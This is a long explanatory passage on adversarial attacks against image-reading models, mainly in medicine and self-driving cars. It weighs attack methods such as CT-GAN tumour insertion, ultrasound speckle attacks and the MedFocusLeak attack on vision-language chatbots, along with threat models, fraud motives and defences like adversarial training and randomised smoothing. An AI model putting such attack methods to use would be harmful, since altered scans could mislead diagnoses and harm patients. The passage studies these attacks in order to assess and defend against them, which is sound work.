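Ma and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that altered medical images are easy to detect. A network converts an image into successive sets of internal numbers, called features, before it gives an answer. Using only these features, simple detectors separated altered from unaltered images with an AUROC above 0.98 for every attack the team tried on all three kinds of image. They propose that the attacks change large areas outside the diseased part of the image, which gives the features recognisably different values.

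One way to measure the difference is local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many directions the data spread in around a given image:

LID(x) = −[ (1/n) Σ log(rᵢ / rₙ) ]⁻¹

Here rᵢ is the distance from the image's features to those of its i-th nearest neighbour, and rₙ is the distance to the furthest of the n neighbours. If the neighbours fill a space of d dimensions evenly, the estimate is about d. Ordinary scans vary in relatively few directions, and an attack can change the estimate by pushing an image away from them. The detector computes the estimate separately for each layer of the network.

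An AUROC of 0.98 may still be too low for a hospital to rely on if attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of altered scans and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. In a hospital that handles 100,000 scans a year, ten of them altered, it would flag nine or ten altered scans and about 5,000 genuine ones. Staff who had to check them all might soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

Bortsova and colleagues note that many defences are easy to defeat once the attacker knows about them. Newer attacks also avoid the widespread changes that Ma and colleagues described. In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) use one network to outline the lesion, then alter only the pixels inside the outline, with a penalty for disturbing the local texture. They tested the method on research classifiers for skin and retinal images and report that it transfers better to other models and is less noticeable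 than earlier attacks. A detector that checks the network's features might still catch it, because those features have to change for the diagnosis to change.

### When the attacker has only a substitute

Finlayson and colleagues called an attack black-box when they computed it on a separately trained network with the same architecture as the target. The two networks also had the same pre-training and were presumably trained on the same medical images. An outsider who attacks a hospital's model may have none of these advantages.

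Bortsova and colleagues varied, one at a time, the conditions that might affect whether an attack built on a substitute model also fools the target model. They trained research models to find diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, abnormalities in chest X-rays, and breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes in microscope images. Some networks were pre-trained on ImageNet and others started from random weights. The team trained some pairs of target and substitute on the same medical data and others on different data, and repeated the comparisons with matching and differing architectures. They tuned the size of the perturbation so that attacks transferred as well as possible while remaining hard to see.

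Transfer attacks could be much more successful when both networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet, even if their architectures differed. The effect was larger on tasks where pre-training had improved accuracy more. This is plausibly because both networks keep much of what they learned from ImageNet, so they share weaknesses that an attacker can find in either one. The attacks were considerably less successful when the networks were trained on different data, and even less so when their architectures also differed.

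The black-box results from 2018 are therefore close to the attacker's best case. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration announced its first approval of an image-reading algorithm that can make a diagnosis without a clinician, for certain diabetic eye problems. The retinal classifier of Finlayson and colleagues did similar work, but their result can't be assumed to hold for a commercial product. Training on private images makes a good substitute model harder for an attacker to build, though starting from a standard pre-trained network reduces that protection.

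Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers not rely only on standard networks and public data, and that they not disclose design details. The last recommendation conflicts with medical practice, because journals and regulators want to know how a test works. Finlayson and colleagues expected most architectures to become public for that reason.

### Inserting and removing tumours

In all these attacks the image still shows the patient's true condition, and a radiologist who looked at it should reach the right diagnosis. Mirsky and colleagues instead changed what the scan shows. Their software, CT-GAN, cuts a small block out of a three-dimensional chest scan, uses a generative network to fill it with either healthy tissue or tissue that contains a tumour, and puts it back. They trained this network against a second one that tried to tell completed images from real ones.

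Three radiologists diagnosed 70 altered and 30 authentic CT scans. Before they knew about the attack, they diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had a false tumour added, and judged 94% of those whose tumours had been removed from the scan to be healthy. After learning of the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones. The warning presumably helped more with added tumours because radiologists can examine a suspicious tumour, while a well-made removal leaves only normal-looking lung.

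With only three readers, these percentages are a poor guide to how radiologists in general would perform. The mix of scans was also artificial, since 70% were false. A radiologist who suspected tampering could compare the scan with an earlier one or order another test, but in ordinary work would have little reason to suspect it. Mirsky and colleagues point out that doctors sometimes treat a patient based on a scan alone, and that a false finding can disrupt someone's life through months of follow-up even without surgery.

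The altered scans also fooled a research model for lung cancer screening in every case. Better resistance to small perturbations would not have helped, because the model correctly reported what the altered scans showed. Software that protects the file between scanner and reader is a more promising defense against this attack than a more robust classifier.

Bortsova and colleagues nevertheless consider small-perturbation attacks more likely than realistic changes to content, which are hard to control and need a lot of training data. CT-GAN counts against the point about data, since it worked with relatively few training scans. But Mirsky and colleagues tested it only on lung cancer, and an attacker targeting a different disease would have to retrain it.

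### Redrawing the outline of a nodule

Many medical models perform segmentation, which means marking the exact area that an organ or lesion covers. Doctors can use the outline to measure a nodule and see whether it has grown. In *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) attacked a research segmentation model, a U-Net they had trained on a public collection of ultrasound clips covering 192 nodules from 167 patients. They used 140 nodules for training and 21 for validation, then attacked one image from each of the remaining 31.

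They measured the model's performance with the Dice score, which compares the predicted area A with the area B that radiologists had marked:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the areas don't overlap. On unaltered images it averaged 0.76.

Both attacks were black-box, meaning the attacker could submit 500 versions of each image and see only the resulting outlines. One attack strengthened the speckle, the grainy pattern found in all ultrasound images, near the edge of the predicted nodule. The other, a frequency attack, split the image into coarse and fine patterns and disturbed those of medium fineness, which carry much of the tissue texture. The speckle attack reduced the average Dice score to 0.47. If the two outlines are the same size, less than half of each overlaps the other at that score. The frequency attack reduced the score to 0.65, while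 a general-purpose black-box attack with the same number of queries reduced it only to 0.75.

Dietrich and McShannon then tried three defences that process the image when the model is in use and require no retraining. The first averages the model's outputs over several randomly resized and blurred copies. The second applies a fixed blur and filter to remove noise. The third makes varied copies and gives more weight to pixels on which the resulting outlines agree. These are the average Dice scores:

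| Defence | No attack | Speckle attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Random resizing and blurring | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Fixed noise removal | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Agreement between varied copies | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

All three defences gave a statistically significant improvement against the speckle attack, with almost no loss of performance on unaltered images. The best, noise removal, recovered only about 36% of the performance lost to the attack. None of the defences significantly improved the Dice score against the frequency attack, but with 31 images the study had less than a 5% chance of detecting effects as small as those it observed. Under this attack, the defences helped the model find more of the nodule but also made it mark more healthy tissue as nodule.

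The experiment favoured the attacker by using the radiologists' true outline, which a real attacker would rarely have, to judge which changes did most damage. It also favoured the defences, because the attacker did not account for them. An attacker who did might have beaten them. Dietrich and McShannon call the work a stress test, not a simulation of a real attack.

It is also unclear whether a sonographer would notice the changes, because no human readers took part. The speckle attack scored 0.94 on a standard measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical, but its largest pixel change was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than 13 times the maximum allowed in the 2018 experiments.

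### Adding the written report

A model that reads a patient's notes as well as the X-ray has a second source of evidence, which might protect it if someone alters the image. Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues tested this in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* (2025), using research models that classify patients as normal or abnormal. The data came from an Indiana University collection of 3,999 cases with front and side chest X-rays and a written report.

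They combined images and text in three ways. Early fusion merges the features from both sources and classifies the result. In late fusion, an image model and a text model each produce an answer, and a final layer learns how much weight to give each one. An ensemble, the simplest of the three, adds the two models' scores. The table shows F1 scores out of 100. F1 uses the same formula as the Dice score but counts patients instead of pixels.

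| Attack | Early fusion | Late fusion | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 93.7 | 91.9 |
| Image altered (PGD, ε = 0.03) | 90.5 | 92.3 | 14.7 |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 49.6 | 33.0 | 57.2 |
| Both | 12.5 | 31.3 | 0.7 |

The same attack reduced the score of the image model alone to zero. Mozhegova and colleagues conclude that combining sources can make a system more robust, but much of the apparent protection from early and late fusion may have come from a doctor's diagnosis. The text they supplied included the "impression", in which the radiologist states a conclusion such as "No acute pulmonary disease". A model given this text can largely rely on it instead of the X-ray. The impression would not exist yet if the hospital wanted the model to read the image first.

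A second source offers little protection if the system can't discount a corrupted one. In the ensemble, an altered image can push the image model's score so far in the wrong direction that it outweighs the text model's correct score. Late fusion largely avoided this because its final layer had learned to weigh the two sources, but it did worst of the three when the attacker changed only the text.

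A person would probably catch the text attack, because the automatic synonyms produced phrases such as "cold-shoulder megacardia" and the statement that the lungs "are authorize". Fluent but false notes would be harder to spot, though a false note, like a false tumour, changes the evidence itself.

### Chatbots that read scans

Vision-language models can describe a scan in words and suggest a diagnosis. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked six of them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are general chatbots, InternVL and Qwen2.5-VL are general models that anyone can download, and MedVLM-R1 and BioMedLlama-Vision are research models specialised for medicine.

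Unlike LatAtk, the MedFocusLeak attack leaves the diseased area untouched and alters patches of background by up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps. The attacker computes the changes on four freely available image-reading networks, then uses the altered image on the target. One part of the calculation makes the networks' representation of the image resemble that of a false diagnosis, and another shifts their attention away from the lesion and towards the background.

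*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a general study of vision-language models, helps explain why the second part matters. It compared which fifth of an image different networks treated as most important. For the chatbot LLaVA and one common substitute, the two regions shared 11.2% of the total area they covered, almost the same as the 11.1% or so expected for regions chosen at random. An attack that disturbs the region most important to the substitute can therefore miss what the target uses. This fits the results of Ghosh and colleagues, whose attack's score fell from 0.74 to 0.55 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.46 to 0.27 on Gemini 2.5 Pro when the attention component was removed.

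In the main comparison, the MedFocusLeak attack scored 0.79 on InternVL, 0.75 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.68 on BioMedLlama-Vision, more than any of the five earlier attacks. Another language model assigned these scores, giving high marks when the target model's answer changed important clinical details but remained plausible, so they are not error rates. In one example the target described a brain scan with a possible tumour as normal, and in another it described a probable mole as suspected melanoma.

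The evidence for GPT-5 is less clear. Ghosh and colleagues write that their attack scored 0.408 on a combined measure of attack success and image similarity, nearly double the 0.225 of the strongest earlier attack. But their table lists a score of 0.330 for an earlier attack on GPT-5, which would make the improvement much smaller. They also suggest that models trained to reason step by step resist attacks better, since MedVLM-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had lower scores than InternVL. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that reasoning is the cause.

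Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, rated how well image quality was preserved in 30 altered images of each type of scan. MedFocusLeak averaged 3.5, compared with 3.1 and 1.5 for two earlier attacks. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the changes are subtle enough to deceive human experts. Testing that directly would require asking experienced radiologists to pick out the altered scans from a set that also included untouched ones.

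## Would anyone attack a car or a hospital this way?

Researchers who have searched collections of AI incidents have found no crime in which someone used an adversarial example against a vehicle or a medical imaging system. Attackers could achieve most goals with a simpler method. The most likely exceptions are people who already send images to a system whose output affects their income, and attackers who need an error that nobody else will notice.

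Security engineers describe a possible attack with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A realistic threat model also includes the resources the attack requires, because an attacker with several ways to reach a goal will usually choose the one that requires the fewest.

### Billing fraud and drug trials

*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) starts from fraud that already exists. American doctors and hospitals send insurers a code for each diagnosis and treatment, and the codes determine the payment. Some providers "upcode", submitting a more expensive code than the case justifies. *Procedure code overutilization detection from healthcare claims using unsupervised deep learning methods* cites a conservative estimate that fraud of all kinds took 3% of US health spending in 2019, or more than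 $100 billion. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where two of the *Science* article's authors worked, summarised the article as concluding that health insurance is a very feasible place for adversarial attacks to move from theory to practice.

Insurers already use machine learning to make a first decision on claims. Finlayson's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) describes how providers try different combinations of codes and learn which ones the insurer accepts. Several codes often fit the same procedure, so this need not involve an outright lie. Finlayson thinks it is reasonable to call this an adversarial attack already, though a technically boring one.

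The step from codes to images was hypothetical. In their 2018 paper, Finlayson and colleagues imagined an insurer that uses a model to confirm from a photograph that a mole needs surgery. An insurer would have reason to check, since a dermatologist in Florida had received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. A dishonest dermatologist could alter photographs of borderline moles so that the model always approved the operation.

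A drug company might gain far more from a single attack. Trials of cancer drugs often use chest scans to measure tumours, and if regulators required a model to measure them, small changes to the scans could produce a favourable result. The 2018 paper cites an estimated median revenue of $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval. Insurers could have the opposite motive to doctors. If a model's diagnosis of diabetic eye disease obliged an insurer to pay for surgery, the insurer could save money by altering mildly positive images.

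In each of these scenarios the attacker handles the images as part of normal work, so they don't have to break into a network. They do need the model's weights or a good substitute, and someone able to run the attack. Finlayson and colleagues published their code, which reduces the skill required.

Matthew Lungren, associate director of Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, found such attacks a bit far-fetched. "There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system," he said in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019). The case of the Florida dermatologist, who committed fraud without adversarial examples, supports Lungren's point. Finlayson conceded much of this in his FAQ. He could find no insurer or regulator that used image-reading models to approve anything, and adversarial attacks were nowhere near the top of his concerns about medical machine learning.

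Lungren's reply would lose some of its force if insurers did start to check images automatically, because a fraudster would then have to get past the model. Even so, computed noise might not be the easiest way. Finlayson expects that many doctors who would never submit another patient's scan would be comfortable rotating an image, or choosing the most favourable of several. Suppose that a model wrongly approves surgery in 10% of photographs of a borderline mole. If a doctor takes ten photographs and the errors are independent, the chance that the model approves at least one is

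1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Photographs of the same mole resemble each other, so the real chance would probably be lower. But this method needs no special software, and a hash stored by the camera would not reveal it, because every photograph is genuine.

Someone who wanted to injure a patient would have even less use for an adversarial example. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) points out that changing the diagnosis in a medical record takes much less effort than altering a scan undetected, and has the same result. Criminals who attack hospitals today mostly use ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. Finlayson also thought attacks on patients unlikely. He compared them to attacks on pacemakers, which had been possible for more than a decade, though few people seemed motivated to carry them out.

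### A patch or a bag over the sign

An attacker who wants cars to drive through a stop sign can knock it over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of a different sign. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) used these simpler attacks to question the most common example in the field. Knocking down a sign requires no knowledge of machine learning, and it works from every angle and in any light. A designed patch takes expertise and may not work on the target car; most of the patches tested on four production cars failed.

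Stop signs also fall over in the wind, and some junctions that should have one don't. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a self-driving car must handle a missing stop sign safely in any case. If it can't, a classifier that resists patches will not solve the problem.

Drivers who want to avoid speeding tickets have a clearer motive than someone who hopes for a crash. Other researchers had suggested that such drivers might design a number plate that cameras misread. Gilmer and colleagues reply that if the software misread a plate, a person would just review it. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs, or fake mud, would keep both the software and the reviewer from reading it.

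A designed patch has an advantage over a bag because human drivers can still read the sign. Nobody reports the sign missing, so the patch may stay up for weeks, and it affects only cars with vulnerable software. This would matter little to an attacker who wanted any crash at all, but it might matter a lot to one who wanted to discredit or extort a particular manufacturer. False signs can be selective in the same way. A stolen stop sign would fool everyone, but most people did not take the DiffSign images for real signs, so a car could brake for the poster while the driver behind saw no reason to slow down.

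Attackers can also reuse a patch, which spreads the design time over many copies. If a patch takes D hours to design and each copy takes c hours to print and put up, n copies take an average of D/n + c hours each. With 200 hours of design and half an hour per copy, ten patches take 20.5 hours each and a thousand take 0.7 hours each. Cars of one model usually run similar software, so a patch that fools one has a good chance of fooling the others. But putting a bag over a sign also takes about half an hour and needs no design, so the patch never becomes quicker than the bag, however many copies are made. An attacker would have reason to prefer the patch only if it lasted longer or carried less risk of arrest.

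A patch is also easier to deny, because stickers on a sign look like ordinary vandalism, while a person caught with a bag and a ladder would struggle to explain what they were doing. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable attack can give the attacker better deniability and more time before anyone detects it. But the manufacturer may change the software during that time. According to Raff and colleagues, retraining a model every three months can greatly reduce the success of attacks built on an older version.

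### Do researchers study the wrong attackers?

Gilmer and colleagues criticised work on defences more broadly. Most of these papers assume that the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a small budget ε. The team looked for a real product whose attackers would need the changed image to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate this. Spammers design their images from scratch. A model that resists small changes may do nothing to stop either group.

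An attacker can leave the image unchanged and wait for the model to make an ordinary mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many defences increase the number of ordinary mistakes, so they make this attack easier.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics and that security staff have therefore given adversarial machine learning a low priority. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues described data from a security company's deep learning system for detecting phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. The team examined a small number of the others and found evasion techniques that were decades old.

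In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The number of queries, the usual measure of the resources an attack takes, therefore leaves out the time people spend on it. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none included human effort. The money and effort needed to design a patch or alter a scan are just as uncertain.

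Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, partly disagreed with its argument and said so in the paper. In his view, the number of errors a model makes matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. An attacker can do little with a car that misreads one sign in a thousand for no apparent reason. A patch that fools the car on every pass is far more useful to an attacker, even if the model makes fewer mistakes overall.

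Goodfellow also thought it unrealistic to assume either that attackers are always present or that they never are. The paper reproduces a comparison from his earlier work between an undefended model and one trained to resist attack. The defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, or for about one in 14 inputs, and nobody expects that large a share of road signs to be altered.

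Raff and colleagues turned this trade-off into a formula. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If all errors cost the same, robustness is worthwhile only when

z < A × p

A model with 95% accuracy that faces attacks in 1% of its inputs can afford to lose up to 0.95 percentage points. If only one input in a million is an attack, the limit falls to 0.000095 points. But an error chosen by an attacker may do much more damage than an ordinary one. When it costs k times as much, their equation gives

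z < kpA / (1 − p + kp)

With one attack per million inputs and k = 1,000, robustness is worth a loss of at most about 0.095 points. When attacks are this rare, the decision depends heavily on k, which nobody has measured for cars or scans. The formula also leaves out the extra cost of training, and that cost makes robustness less attractive.

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models now. They make exceptions for governments, banks and firms whose models customers build into their own products, which could include a company that supplies perception software to several carmakers. They also expect that as companies close the easier routes of attack, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest option left.

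### Incidents and demonstrations

Apruzzese and colleagues looked in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples, but said they could not yet prove how real attackers behave. In health care, AuntMinnie's *Are AI algorithms vulnerable to manipulation by users?*, a trade press report on the *Science* article, said that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge attack of this kind, although upcoding was rampant. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeated the view that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, but it covered only systems that detect network intrusions.

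Raff and colleagues examined eight cases that others had described as real or practical attacks, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. None involved a vehicle or a medical image. Only one was clearly a crime. Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face recognition check, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. They fooled a model with inputs made for the purpose, but a different way of verifying identity would have done more to stop them than a more robust model. Most of the other cases were academic experiments or weaknesses that outsiders had reported to the affected company.

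The tests on production cars and the covert test of a hospital network are also demonstrations of this kind. They are evidence that certain attacks are possible, but not much evidence of how many people want to carry them out.

The lack of recorded attacks is weaker evidence if victims would not recognise one. To identify an attack after a crash, investigators would have to keep the altered sign and run the car's software on images of it. A hospital would need the original scan for comparison. If they identified 5% of attacks, the chance of finding none would be about 36% after 20 attacks (0.95²⁰) and less than 1% after 100. The 5% is only a guess, but it suggests that a large campaign would probably have been discovered, while a handful of attacks might not. These surveys also drew on general collections of AI incidents, and a thorough search would have to include crash investigations and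 reports of medical device failures.

### Robustness without an attacker

Some researchers think that adversarial robustness matters even if nobody attacks. Finlayson argues in his FAQ that adversarial methods help measure how badly a model can perform on unfamiliar data, and reveal that it has not learned which features of an image should not affect its answer. Lungren has doubts about fraud, but he also considers protection against attacks one way to improve medical systems before they reach patients. If they are right, attacking a model is a quick way to find faults that rare natural images would eventually expose.

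Rare natural images can cause serious errors. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, tested 25 vision-language models on 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of unusual anatomy, such as extra fingers, fused kidneys or organs on the opposite side of the body. The questions were basic, such as how many kidneys the image shows. Average accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy. Three medical students scored 91% on typical anatomy and 83% on unusual anatomy.

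The models often gave the answer that would be right for most people. When a patient had a single fused kidney, they reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases. GPT-5 scored highest on the unusual images, at 44%, compared with 80% on typical ones. Size made little difference. The largest Qwen3-VL model has over 100 times as many weights as the smallest, but they scored 25.9% and 25.0% on unusual anatomy. Telling the models that rare anatomy was possible helped most of them by 4 to 14 percentage points. More reasoning changed the results by only 1 to 4 points. When the models could answer "unsure", they did so for only 2.5% of the unusual images.

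These errors could affect many patients. A horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys join at the bottom, occurs in about one person in 500, so a hospital that scans 20,000 abdomens a year might see 40 of them. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Mayer and colleagues also caution that their results don't apply to conventional systems built for a single imaging task.

Mayer and colleagues chose their images from knowledge of anatomy rather than by searching for changes that raised the loss, so their study does not show that an adversarial attack would have found the same weakness. An attack limited to small changes to a scan of two normal kidneys can produce only scans almost identical to it, not one of a horseshoe kidney. Adversarial training on the normal scan would teach the model to keep answering "two", which is the wrong answer for the patient with the fused kidney.

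Some theory supports a link between attacks and natural errors. Gilmer and colleagues describe an earlier proof, for one artificial dataset with many dimensions, that even when ordinary errors are very rare, a typical input is close to one the model gets wrong. An attacker could reliably find errors in a model that made fewer than one ordinary mistake in 100 million. The only way to make a model much more robust on that data was to reduce its ordinary errors. Nobody had shown that the same limit holds for photographs or scans. Goodfellow, however, points out that the errors produced by the fast gradient sign method occupy zero volume in the space of images, so natural disturbance would practically never produce them. Removing those errors would help only against an attacker.

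Adversarial training doesn't necessarily protect a model from larger, visible changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Its accuracy fell to 0% on images in which only the background was altered and the digit was still easy to read. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, typically after only six attempts. A random line is more like a scratch on a lens than a computed attack. But Gilmer and colleagues did not report how an ordinary classifier handled the same lines, so we can't tell from this test whether adversarial training helped a little or made things worse.

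Raff and colleagues say that robust models are not usually more accurate on natural data, though they cite no experiment for this. Gilmer and colleagues suggest training a model on some kinds of visible change and testing it on others left out of training. Such a test could reveal faults that attacks limited to small changes would miss, and would be useful whether or not anyone would attack the system.

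## How much protection do defences give?

Defences can make small changes to an image much less effective, but they do little against changes they were not designed for. Under a standard attack, the most robust model on the best-known benchmark still gets a quarter of the images wrong. Mathematical guarantees cover either a single patch of limited size or changes much smaller than a sticker. Many other published defences failed when attackers designed attacks with them in mind.

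### Training on attacked images

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while they train it. The aim is to find the weights θ that do best against the worst permitted change:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The part in brackets is the attack. For each batch of training images, the software runs several steps of PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. It has to compute new attacks for every batch because a change that caused errors with the old weights may not cause them with the new ones.

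All these attacks take computing time. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual when the attack has ten steps. The paper's best CIFAR-10 model was trained on 300 million synthetic images, needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and reached a robust accuracy of 74%. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from the results of many smaller models that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computing developers use. Reaching that level by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips of the time. In a small test, people also got only about 90% of the attacked images right, because some of the changes had made the original label wrong.

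Moderate robustness costs far less. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that robust training of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, took ten hours on one A100 chip for a smaller version and about six days on four chips for a larger one. A carmaker could easily afford that much computing.

Developers can reduce computation further by training against the one-step FGSM attack, but the model may then learn to resist only that attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained this way with a perturbation budget of 8/255 correctly classified 84.89% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but none under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. With half the budget, the same training gave a robust accuracy of 61.58%. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a one-step method that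 had collapsed in half of its runs. All four runs with the safeguard succeeded, with an average robust accuracy of 50.45% at 8/255. The only method that did better in the comparison needed several times as much computation.

The loss of ordinary accuracy is easy to overlook because papers on robust models seldom report an undefended model's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. In the table, the first two columns of figures are for the most robust model on each benchmark. The last column gives the average loss of ordinary accuracy across all the robust models, each compared with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture.

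| Benchmark and budget | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model | Average accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% | 8.52 points |

The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, so better models may exist. The network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 scores 44.04% in the first of these tests, so robust accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points in seven years. An attacker can still change the answer on about one in five of the CIFAR-10 images that the best model normally gets right. None of these benchmarks uses road scenes or medical scans, and each figure is an average, so protection may be weaker for some categories.

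These figures, together with the earlier trade-off between robustness and accuracy, show how common attacks must be before adversarial training is worthwhile. Suppose that an undefended CIFAR-10 model gets every attacked image wrong, and that a defended one loses 7.59 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images but gets 53.44% of attacked images right, the average for the leaderboard. If all errors are equally harmful, the defended model is better only when attacks make up more than about 12% of inputs. If an error under attack is 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one input in 7,000.

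Adversarial training works better against an attacker who can't see the model's weights, provided the attacker stays within the budget used in training. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that black-box attacks succeeded at most 12.5% of the time against the strongest ImageNet model in its tests. Keeping the weights secret also helped in the earlier CIFAR-10 tests. In *RobustBlack*, attackers did best when they built the attack on a substitute model that was also robust, because robust models tend to have similar gradient directions.

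That condition matters because an attacker using a sticker need not stay within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023), in *Safety-critical computer vision*, tested many combinations of attack and defence and found that protection against one attack or measure of perturbation size did not reliably extend to others. Every defence they tested also reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

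### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

A better attack could lower any of the robust accuracies above. Randomised smoothing instead gives a guarantee that holds against every attack within a certain distance, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large that distance is. The method can use any classifier that copes well with noise:

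1. The software makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the system's answer.
3. From the counts, the software calculates p, a cautious estimate of the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.
4. If p is more than one half, no change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the answer, where

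R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. To see where the formula comes from, suppose the classifier's decision boundary is flat and lies at distance d from the image. A noisy copy then stays on the correct side with probability p = Φ(d/σ), so d = σΦ⁻¹(p). If an attacker moves the image towards the boundary by less than d, more than half of the noisy copies are still on the correct side, so the majority doesn't change. A boundary of any other shape with the same p is at least as safe.

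Yan and Yin give the more general form, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the first and second most common labels. The simpler formula is the special case in which the second label has all the remaining probability, so p₂ = 1 − p₁.

Take σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the radius is

R = 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64

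If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image, each number can change by 0.64/√150,528 ≈ 0.00165, which is about 0.42 of one grey level on the 0–255 scale. An 8-bit image can't record a change that small. The attacker could change about 18% of the numbers by one full level each and stay within the guarantee. Changing every number by one level, as in the stop sign example at the start, gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.52, which is outside the guarantee.

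A conspicuous patch is much further outside the radius. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of the picture and contains 7,500 numbers. Changing each number by half the brightness range gives an ℓ2 size of 0.5 × √7,500 ≈ 43, or 68 times the radius. The smoothed classifier may still classify such an image correctly, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Even within the radius, smoothing guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so it can certify a mistake such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Adding more noise increases R for the same p, but makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers p.

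The software can't compute p exactly, so it estimates it from a sample. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a typical setup on ImageNet, with σ = 0.5, 10,000 noisy copies and a 0.001 risk of error. If 9,000 of the copies agree, the cautious estimate of p is about 0.891 and the radius falls from 0.64 to about 0.615. Even if all 10,000 agree, the radius can't exceed about 1.60.

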